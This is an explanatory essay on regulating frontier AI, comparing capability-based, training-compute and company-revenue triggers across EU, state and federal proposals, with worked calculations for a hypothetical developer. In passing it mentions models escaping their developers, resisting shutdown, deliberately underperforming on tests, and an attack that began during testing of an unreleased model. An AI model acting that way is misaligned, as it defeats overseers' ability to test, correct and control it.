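To base a duty on ability, someone has to turn a general worry into a test with a result. Suppose Calder must do this for biological weapons:

1. It names the hazard, which is that its model might help a person produce a known pathogen.
2. It sets a level. Calder decides that the model crosses the line if it raises the success rate of people with basic laboratory training by 20 percentage points on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.
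3. It runs the test. Fifty students work with the model and fifty with only the internet. If 5 of the internet group succeed and 18 of the model group do, the success rates are 10% and 36%, and the gain is 26 points.
4. It applies the safeguards it has tied to that level. Before release, Calder adds a filter for dangerous requests, watches for suspicious accounts and tightens security around the weights.

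If Calder tests the model with its refusals switched on, the result shows what an ordinary user can get, but a thief who removes the refusals may get much more. Calder should also set the 20-point line before it sees the results, since a company that chooses the line afterwards can always choose one that its model has not crossed.

Developers already use capability thresholds as triggers in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Naver and G42, and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, begins by identifying dangerous levels of capability.

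OpenAI classifies a model as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and the higher one concerns novel weapons.

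### Who chooses the hazards and the levels

OpenAI's framework assigns a level to a danger only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. In April 2025, three kinds of ability met all five criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological dangers, long-range autonomy, and deliberate underperformance on tests in a separate research category because they did not yet meet the criteria.

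A legislature might choose differently, since a state has no obvious reason to wait until a danger is easy to measure. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons. The research category also included models' ability to work towards a goal over a long period, which was part of what went wrong at Hugging Face 15 months later. OpenAI was already tracking its models' hacking ability, but it had not finished setting a level for this one.

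Legal duties may already affect these lists. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies the same four hazards, which suggests that outside rules can lead a company to assess dangers it would otherwise treat separately.

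A law that requires a company to set levels does not ensure that those levels are good. METR (2025) published a sample framework for developers to adapt, based mainly on the EU code and partly on California's SB 53. It warned that it did not believe the sample reduces risks to an acceptable degree, and that a company following it might not fully comply with the rules. A state could check that Calder had copied every heading in the sample and still learn little about whether the 20-point line was sensible.

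It could also have trouble checking the results. Brundage et al. (2026) concluded that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The federal reviews under the June order do not solve this problem for the public. CBS News reports that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or disclose which companies took part.

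Companies' own rules can still be demanding. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that since the Hugging Face attack, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside customers. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it works to meet its own standards. These are real sacrifices for a company in a race. But the policy doesn't bind competitors, and OpenAI can rewrite it whenever it likes.

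### How the EU designates a model

The EU AI Act gives a public authority part of this decision. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

A provider whose model meets that condition must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue at the same time that its model is an exception because the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can accept or reject the argument. If Calder had used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that only predicts the weather, it would probably not need this procedure, because the model would hardly count as general-purpose. A weak chatbot from an inefficient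 training run would be a better candidate for the exception.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy;
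- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- the results of capability tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only six months or more after the decision, and only with new reasons.

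Only one item on this list directly concerns what the model can do. User numbers help estimate how widely a fault would spread, which matters for a model that gives bad medical advice. They are of very little use in judging the risk from a pathogen, where one competent user might be enough to cause the harm. The Act's main definition also compares a model with its most advanced rivals. If Calder's model can help a novice make a pathogen today, it will still be able to do so in three years, when other models are far more advanced. A fixed hazard level would keep such a model under the rules for as long as the danger lasted.

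### Testing before anyone knows whether the duty applies

If a law based purely on ability requires tests only for dangerous models, Calder cannot know whether it has to test a model until it has done so. A careless developer could skip the test and truthfully say it knew of no danger. To punish the developer for not finding out, a regulator would first have to prove that the model was dangerous.

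Supporters of capability-based duties reply that a law can work in two stages. A simple threshold, usually based on training compute or money, determines which developers must test their models, and the results determine which safeguards they must apply. Doctors screen for disease in a similar way, with a simple check for many people and a biopsy for a few.

The savings can be large. Suppose 500 companies train language models and a full set of hazard tests costs $3 million. Testing every company's model would cost $1.5 billion. A filter that picks out 10 companies would reduce the cost to $30 million, but a dangerous model from any of the other 490 would go untested.

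The Hawley–Blumenthal bill follows this design. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the bill's threshold at more than 10^26 operations and its minimum fine at $1 million for each day of non-compliance. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that a developer above the threshold would have to submit its model to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting it on the market. Calder would have no say in how hard the tests were.

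Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would give the government a much narrower power. According to Baker Botts, the bill would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Covered developers would have to test for serious risks and let registered outside evaluators review their work. An evaluator who found a listed type of imminent danger would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

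The government could then block the model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. These limits partly address the Cato Institute's fear that officials could use safety as a pretext. They also suit Anthropic, which would be subject to the law. The bill would override some state rules.

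When a threshold takes effect matters as much as where it is set. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act's basic duties would begin on the day a training run crosses the computing threshold, with no minimum revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act would take effect much later in a system's life. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if their operators offered them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would also exclude incidents that occur during structured testing.

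The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test that used an unreleased model, so it might fall outside Lieu's bill, even though he introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. A sales-based filter has the same weakness as a contract clause, because a model can do harm before it has any customers.

Two stages do not solve every problem. A small model with one dangerous skill can escape the filter, and an authority needs something like the Commission's power of designation to cover it. The second stage also depends on tests that work. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework in June, naming cyber offence, biological misuse and autonomy among its concerns. In a commentary with the same title, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that the plan's evaluations and audits rely on methods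 that do not exist yet.

That objection is a stronger argument against automatic penalties for a bad score than against a duty to test. Even if Calder's test is crude, a regulator can learn something from the result and ask for a better test.

### When the government should step in

Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 would give the government power over dangerous models, but at different points in a model's life. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the plan of Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announces the SAFE AI Act, a bill from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for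 AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on November 30. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the bills from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar.

| Proposal | Date | Main point of control |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Introduced September 23 and 24 | Before training |
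| Cantwell | October 7 | Before release |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | November 19 | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger |
| Amodei | November 30 | Before training, before internal use and before release |

Under Cantwell's plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write measurable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met those standards. Systems that show dangerous abilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that may bypass safety controls, would receive closer review. The plan also calls for specialised standards for open-source models. This makes sense because if Calder published its model's weights, it could no longer rely on filtering requests or closing accounts.

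The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from "frontier labs", with civil penalties for violations. The three sponsors did not announce a computing, revenue or capability threshold to define a frontier lab, and they were still seeking advice on the text. Their description does not limit the duties to government suppliers, so Calder would presumably have to comply if it counted as a frontier lab. The emergency power to stop a model would depend on the danger the model posed, so the eventual definition of "serious and immediate danger" is at least as important as the definition of a frontier lab.

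Amodei proposes intervening earlier, with mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally. Independent tests would follow, and the government could block a model that testers find unsafe. Evaluators inside the company would have "employee-like access". Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

He is particularly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He suggests that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for this purpose. If Calder finished a model on March 1, it could not use the model to help build its successor until April 30 under a 60-day wait, or May 30 under a 90-day wait. The rule would apply even if Calder never sold the model. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Trahan's reworked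 FRONTIER Act would also address self-improvement, by adding disclosure and audit requirements.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, and they worry that a government might do it badly. If slowing down proves necessary, they would first specify how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

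### Abilities that nobody may build

Most capability triggers are based on the assumption that a developer can make a dangerous model safe enough to use. Sanders and Casar would ban some models because they assume no safeguard would be enough. As The Standard describes it, their ban covers AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or that could destroy humanity or strip it of power. Their proposal would also restrict systems that might help someone build such AI. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

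The capability level is hard to define. An early September summary of the plan, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), defined superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed" human performance. The Standard's account of the House bill describes it as AI that surpasses human performance. A model that equalled human experts in most fields would meet the first definition but perhaps not the second. Testers also can't safely check whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try. They would have to infer this from narrower abilities, such as hacking or resisting shutdown, and a prosecutor would have to convince a jury that the inference was sound.

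The House bill avoids part of this problem by combining its compute threshold with a pause. It generally defines an advanced system as one whose training used at least 10^25 operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until that department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not yet been released.

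Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build the technology first. His company also has a great deal of money at stake. On the day Amodei published his principles, Casar answered that slowing down would not be enough and that the law must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

If a model could escape all human control, building it would be a terrible way to find that out, and a pause before training would be the safer rule. But the pause treats every large model as if it might escape. During the pause, Calder could not find out whether its next model was harmless, because training it would be illegal.

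## The case for covering every developer above a computing threshold

If a legal duty begins before or during training, developers need a way to tell whether it applies to them before there is a finished model to examine. This is the main reason lawmakers who worry about biological weapons and escaped AI agents have written laws with a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Most defenders of the threshold accept that it is a poor measure of danger. They argue that it is good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that no better measure is available so early.

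### Why legislators count operations

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that tying government scrutiny to a model's abilities would be more direct. But developers often discover those abilities only after training or even release, and by then someone may have stolen the model. They have to plan and budget for computing in advance, however, because a large training run is so expensive.

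The experts who advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047 called the point at which someone can first measure a quantity its "determination time". Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), points out that this timing limits which duties a threshold can trigger. If a law required Calder to protect its model weights during training, for example, a threshold based on the number of users would take effect too late.

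Developers above a high computing threshold are also more likely to be able to afford the paperwork. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and with 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price for chips and left out staff and all computing other than the main run, so the real cost would be higher. Few universities or start-ups can spend that much on one model. Supporters of SB 53 made the same point in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, which describes the companies above the threshold as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

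This protection for small developers weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite research that the computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a $70 million training run would cost about $35 million two years later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that projections put the number at about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

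A computing threshold also applies equally to Calder, to a defence contractor and to a company that gives its models away. Nobody has to judge a developer's politics or its model's opinions to apply it, which partly answers the Cato Institute's worry that officials could use safety as a pretext. Other regulators use similar cut-offs. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Clean Air Act, which requires certain kinds of plant to have a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. Officials don't first have to prove that a particular plant will make someone ill.

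The case for a computing threshold depends on a link between computing and danger. Researchers have found that models trained with more computing make fewer prediction errors, in regular patterns known as scaling laws. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can pose greater risks. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

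They therefore want the computing threshold to serve only as an "initial filter", the first stage of a two-stage law. Crossing it would trigger only duties that cost little to meet, apart from a few precautions during training, such as good security, which the developer could drop if they proved unnecessary. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the thresholds on the same basis and says it would be foolish to decide whether a developer may release a model based on computing alone.

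SB 53 is fairly close to this design. The House bill that would pause all training above 10^25 operations is very far from it.

Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic than the GovAI researchers. They conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they may work best as a first screen. Some people who commented publicly on their draft thought the thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but everyone who addressed the subject acknowledged significant flaws.

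### Working out the total for one model

As well as estimating its total from its chips, a developer can work it out from the design of the model. The European Commission (2025) lists both approaches in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. For the usual kind of language model, the design gives a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. When the model processes one token, each parameter is used in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

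If Calder trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This amount of computing is more than three times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The model would be about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, lists the Llama model among those trained with at least 10^25 operations.

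Calder can check the answer with the hardware method. Its 100,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run should take 900,000 seconds, or a little over ten days. If its records show that the chips were busy for 30 days, Calder needs to explain what they were doing for the other 20.

Calder then improves the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score and adjusts its parameters to do better. If this takes another 7 × 10^25 operations, the total is:

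3.6 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 = 1.06 × 10^26

Calder now counts as a frontier developer in California, although its model has the same number of parameters as before. The whole process costs about $74 million at Heim and Koessler's prices.

The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many recent models are "sparse", meaning they use only some of their parameters at a time. If Calder's model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the first stage would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU's threshold. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a model's announced size about whether the law applies.

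Reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model also has to write the answers it learns from. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If Calder's model learned once from everything it wrote, a quarter of the 7 × 10^25 operations would be writing. Without them, Calder's total would be 8.85 × 10^25, below the American line. The state laws count "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the writing, but a developer this close to the line has a strong reason to argue otherwise.

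*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and leave out earlier test runs and later improvements. Heim and Koessler thought the method hardly mattered because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is true for a company far above the threshold, but Calder's duties would depend on the method.

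### The definitions in each law

The European and American laws differ in the number they use and in what happens when a model passes it.

| Law or bill | Line | Effect of passing it | Operations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk, but the provider can contest this | All work meant to improve the model before deployment, including generating synthetic data |
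| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | The model is a frontier model by definition | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (not enacted) | 10^26 | The model is a frontier model by definition | As in the state laws, but with "substantial" modifications in place of "material" ones |

The EU also uses a lower computing threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model generally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider then has basic duties, such as following copyright law.

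The American texts have no procedure like the EU's for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless. The absence of one makes the rule more predictable but would be a serious fault if the duties were severe.

The three state definitions are almost the same, though New York's originally differed. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, which required both 10^26 operations and a computing cost of more than $100 million. Lawmakers then adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the change on March 27, 2026. The original version would not have covered Calder's $74 million model, but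 the final one does. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois definitions as materially identical to those of the other two states, so Calder should need only one calculation for all three.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. Congress text, copies most of this wording. It counts computing for any "substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. This definition makes sense for deciding when a developer must publish a new report, but it is little use for counting operations because releasing weights involves no training.

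### Adding up the later stages

Heim and Koessler wanted laws to count pre-training alone. They gave three reasons in 2024:

- The research on scaling laws relates a model's performance to its pre-training compute, so there was no evidence for a threshold based on a combined total.
- Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and no more than about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.
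- Developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, so they would have to keep measuring it again.

The second reason is weaker than it used to be, because reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training at some leading companies. In Calder's case, it takes almost twice as many operations as pre-training. Under a law that left it out, the count would be 3.6 × 10^25 operations for a model that took nearly three times as many to make. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists reinforcement learning among the stages that SB 53 includes.

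The point about repeated measurement is still a good one. Suppose Calder has trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^24 on a routine improvement each month. The third improvement brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26. Calder may therefore become a frontier developer through a routine update, and it has to keep a running count for every model it continues to train. This is a fairly small inconvenience for a company that already tracks its spending on chips.

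The EU counts the widest range of computation. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, includes computation used to generate synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If Calder has an existing model write textbooks to train its new one, the operations used to write them count toward the new model's total. The American definitions do not mention synthetic data, so a developer applying them could reasonably leave those operations out.

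### When another company changes the model

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer in New York if it only uses, licenses or hosts another company's model, or builds applications on it. A law firm that puts Calder's model behind its own search page has no training computation to count toward the threshold.

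The EU has a separate rule for a company that retrains the model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission treats the company as a new provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If Calder publishes the weights of its 3.6 × 10^25 model, a company called Marlow could use 5 × 10^24 operations to adapt it to engineering without becoming a provider. Marlow would become one if it used more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations, for example 2 × 10^25. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that a company that modifies a systemic-risk model to this extent must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. Its basic duties, such as documentation, cover only the changes it made.

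Marlow can apply this test only if it knows or can estimate how much computing Calder used. Otherwise, for a systemic-risk model, the Commission replaces the unknown figure with 10^25, which sets the limit at a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Marlow's engineering project would then be over the limit, and Marlow would have duties that it would not have had if Calder had published the number.

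California also considered a rule of this kind. SB 1047 would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, at which a fine-tuned version of a covered model became a covered model itself, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 has no such threshold. It counts the original run together with any modifications "the developer" applies to an earlier model, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase. If Calder published a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and Marlow added 2 × 10^25, the most natural reading is that Marlow has made a frontier model with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

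The same reading gives an odd result for small changes. If Marlow spent only 10^20 operations modifying a model that was already above the line, the modified model's total would also be above 10^26. A court might well decide that Marlow had not "trained" a frontier model, but the statute does not specify how much retraining is too much. A rule like the EU's one-third rule would be a clear improvement.

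Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers, is harder to deal with because the smaller model can learn many of the same abilities with much less computing. If Marlow trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens generated by Calder's 400-billion-parameter model, the training takes 5.4 × 10^23 operations. Generating the tokens takes another 2.4 × 10^24. The total is about 2.9 × 10^24, well below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold.

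New York's original RAISE Act covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. That clause would probably not have caught Marlow, whose total would cost about $2 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. New York dropped the clause when it adopted California's definition. Bommasani and colleagues warned that distillation and large-scale synthetic data require complex accounting, which the state laws mostly don't attempt.

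### Staying below the line

A developer can avoid the duties by using less computing, but Heim and Koessler argue that this is hard to do without making the model worse if the developer's methods stay the same. By contrast, they say, a developer might be able to lower its model's test scores on purpose without making the model much less capable.

Their reply is convincing for a developer that wants a much larger model. If Calder needs 5 × 10^26 operations to match its rivals, stopping at 10^26 would be a large sacrifice to avoid some reports. The reply is weak for a developer near the line. Calder could get its 1.06 × 10^26 model down to exactly 10^26, which is not "greater than" the threshold, by cutting its reinforcement learning by less than 9%, and customers might never notice. Any numerical line has this problem, because the models just below it will usually be very similar to the models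 just above. More developers will stop short if the duties are more burdensome.

Calder might also try to split the work, with one subsidiary doing the pre-training and another the reinforcement learning. This should not reset the count, because the American definitions total the computing for each model, including the original run, though the texts could be clearer. The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies but has no similar provision for their computing.

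Better methods also let developers do more with the same number of operations. Heim and Koessler distinguish this from avoidance because it is ordinary progress in the field. A regulator would see little difference between a company that stayed below 10^26 operations because it used better methods and one that did so to escape the law, and either company's model might be dangerous.

### Checking a developer's figures

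Developers calculate their own computing totals, so a dishonest one could report a lower number. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU Act and President Biden's order both relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them or detect undisclosed training runs. The state laws don't set up a system for measuring computing either. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Researchers who studied that rule found widespread "null compliance."

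Defenders of a computing threshold answer that large training runs leave records. A company that rents chips receives a bill, and the cloud provider already knows how many chips the customer used, for how long, and how the network connected them. Heim and Koessler argue that the provider can confirm these details without seeing the customer's data or the design of its model. Ansari rates such records as usable now.

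A developer's bills for rented chips can show that it stayed below a threshold of 10^26 operations. If each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, reaching the threshold takes at least 28 million chip-hours, so a developer that rented only 20 million from all its suppliers must be below it. Larger bills are weaker evidence because they don't show how the chips were used. Calder's chips sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so its 1.06 × 10^26 operations would take about 74 million chip-hours. If Calder had reported 9 × 10^25 operations, which take 62.5 million chip-hours, it could claim that the other 11 million or so went on failed experiments or on answering customers' questions. An investigator would need Calder's own logs to check.

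Software can help tell these activities apart. Ansari reports that programs have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise the work, and they do worse when a customer spreads training over several providers. A provider could also count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the legal threshold. For this to work across providers, the providers would have to verify who their customers are and share information with each other.

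The Biden administration began to build such a system. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes two rules the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. One would have required American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The other would have required developers and cloud companies to report on models above set thresholds. When President Trump revoked Biden's order, all agency actions under it came under review, which left both rules in doubt.

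Cloud records don't help with a company that owns its chips, and Google, Meta and xAI all run very large data centres of their own. Electricity use shows that a site is busy, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation. Belfield suggests that large data centres could send auditors anonymised reports of their usage. An auditor might also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors could later visit to check the reports.

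Chips could eventually measure computing use directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but these are meant to help engineers find faults, and Ansari thinks they are the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. For now, a government that doubts a company with its own data centre has to rely on documents and people.

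This is less worrying for the largest companies, which announce their models, compete openly on capability and attract outside analysts who estimate their computing. Google would gain little by claiming that its best model fell below 10^26, and few people would believe it. A company such as Calder, which is close to the threshold and gets less attention, would be more tempted to make such a claim.

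The audits in these texts are not well suited to catching false reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Illinois's audit requirement also applies only to large frontier developers. If Calder claimed to have used 9 × 10^25 operations, it would not have to publish a framework or have an auditor read its logs.

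A legislature could close much of this gap by requiring developers to submit a short notice and their computing calculation at a lower threshold, perhaps 5 × 10^25 operations. Officials could then compare the calculation with chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills, and ask for logs if the figures didn't match. This would add little work, because any developer spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run will already have done the calculation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat which companies the law should cover as a question California still has to work out.

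## The case for covering companies by revenue and spending

A large company keeps accounts whether or not it trains AI, and an accountant can check what it earned and spent. Some people therefore want safety law to depend less on counting computing operations and more on the developer's size. Under this entity-based approach, the law covers a company because of a fact such as its revenue or research budget, and the company's duties can extend to everything risky it does.

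*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) makes the main argument for such rules. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Legislators have only partly followed their advice, since the state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover a company only if it also has a model above a computing threshold.

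### Risks that come from the company

Suppose Calder finds a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computing, and a spy copies the description. No model was stolen, but a foreign government can now build much more powerful models of its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a theft like this as an example of a danger that rules about models would not cover. They also mention a saboteur whom a company failed to vet, and a company that quietly abolishes its internal safeguards against such failures.

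Danger can also come from a combination of models. One of Calder's models might be a skilled autonomous agent that has little information about pathogens, while an older, weaker model has a great deal. Both might pass separate tests, even though the agent could query the older model. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

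The paper compares this with banking and medicine. American law mostly regulates drugs one at a time, because what a manufacturer does after shipping a pill rarely makes that pill more dangerous. Regulators also watch a bank as a whole, because its mistakes can quickly make a safe product risky. Calder resembles a bank as long as it runs its models on its own servers, where one security lapse could affect every customer. If it publishes a model's weights, that model becomes more like a drug, because Calder can no longer change the copies.

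Company-wide duties also make it less important to decide when a model counts as new. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one. Calder might make forty small updates in a year and consider none of them substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have Calder report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of its systems, and report big decisions between those reports.

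Anthropic (2026) proposed something similar in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. Developers would publish reports on individual models and a risk report at least every six months. Their security tests would have to cover model weights and algorithmic secrets, such as Calder's training method.

These are good reasons for company-wide duties, but they don't settle which companies should have them. A law could place such duties on anyone who has trained one model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53, which became law less than three months after their paper, is fairly close to it. It requires a large developer's safety framework to cover internal governance and the internal use of its frontier models, according to the text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The law's cybersecurity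 clause mentions only unreleased model weights, so it would not cover Calder's stolen method.

### Why a budget might be a better trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case for a financial threshold with OpenAI's o1, released around the time of Newsom's veto in 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and the model did better when it had more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A test based on OpenAI's research budget would have covered the company whichever method it used.

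They are also wary of rules on particular uses of AI. They cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments when AI affected decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. They argue that a small firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A rule for the five to ten American firms at the frontier would not apply to that small firm.

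Their sample wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one, on AI research aimed at general-purpose models that can reason roughly as well as people or better. Because planned spending counts, a new, very well-funded lab would have duties in its first year.

A budget is also harder to shrink than one training run. Calder could stay under the American computing threshold by trimming its reinforcement learning slightly. A lab that spends $1.5 billion a year would have to cut its research by a third to get down to $1 billion, losing researchers, experiments and chips.

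Spending can be hard to measure, though. If Calder pays $1.4 billion for chips and uses them both to train models and to answer customers' questions, someone has to decide how much of the money went to each use. The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. Congress counts money attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts. This stops a developer from hiding the cost of chips by spreading it over several years, but the Act gives no method for dividing the cost of a shared data centre.

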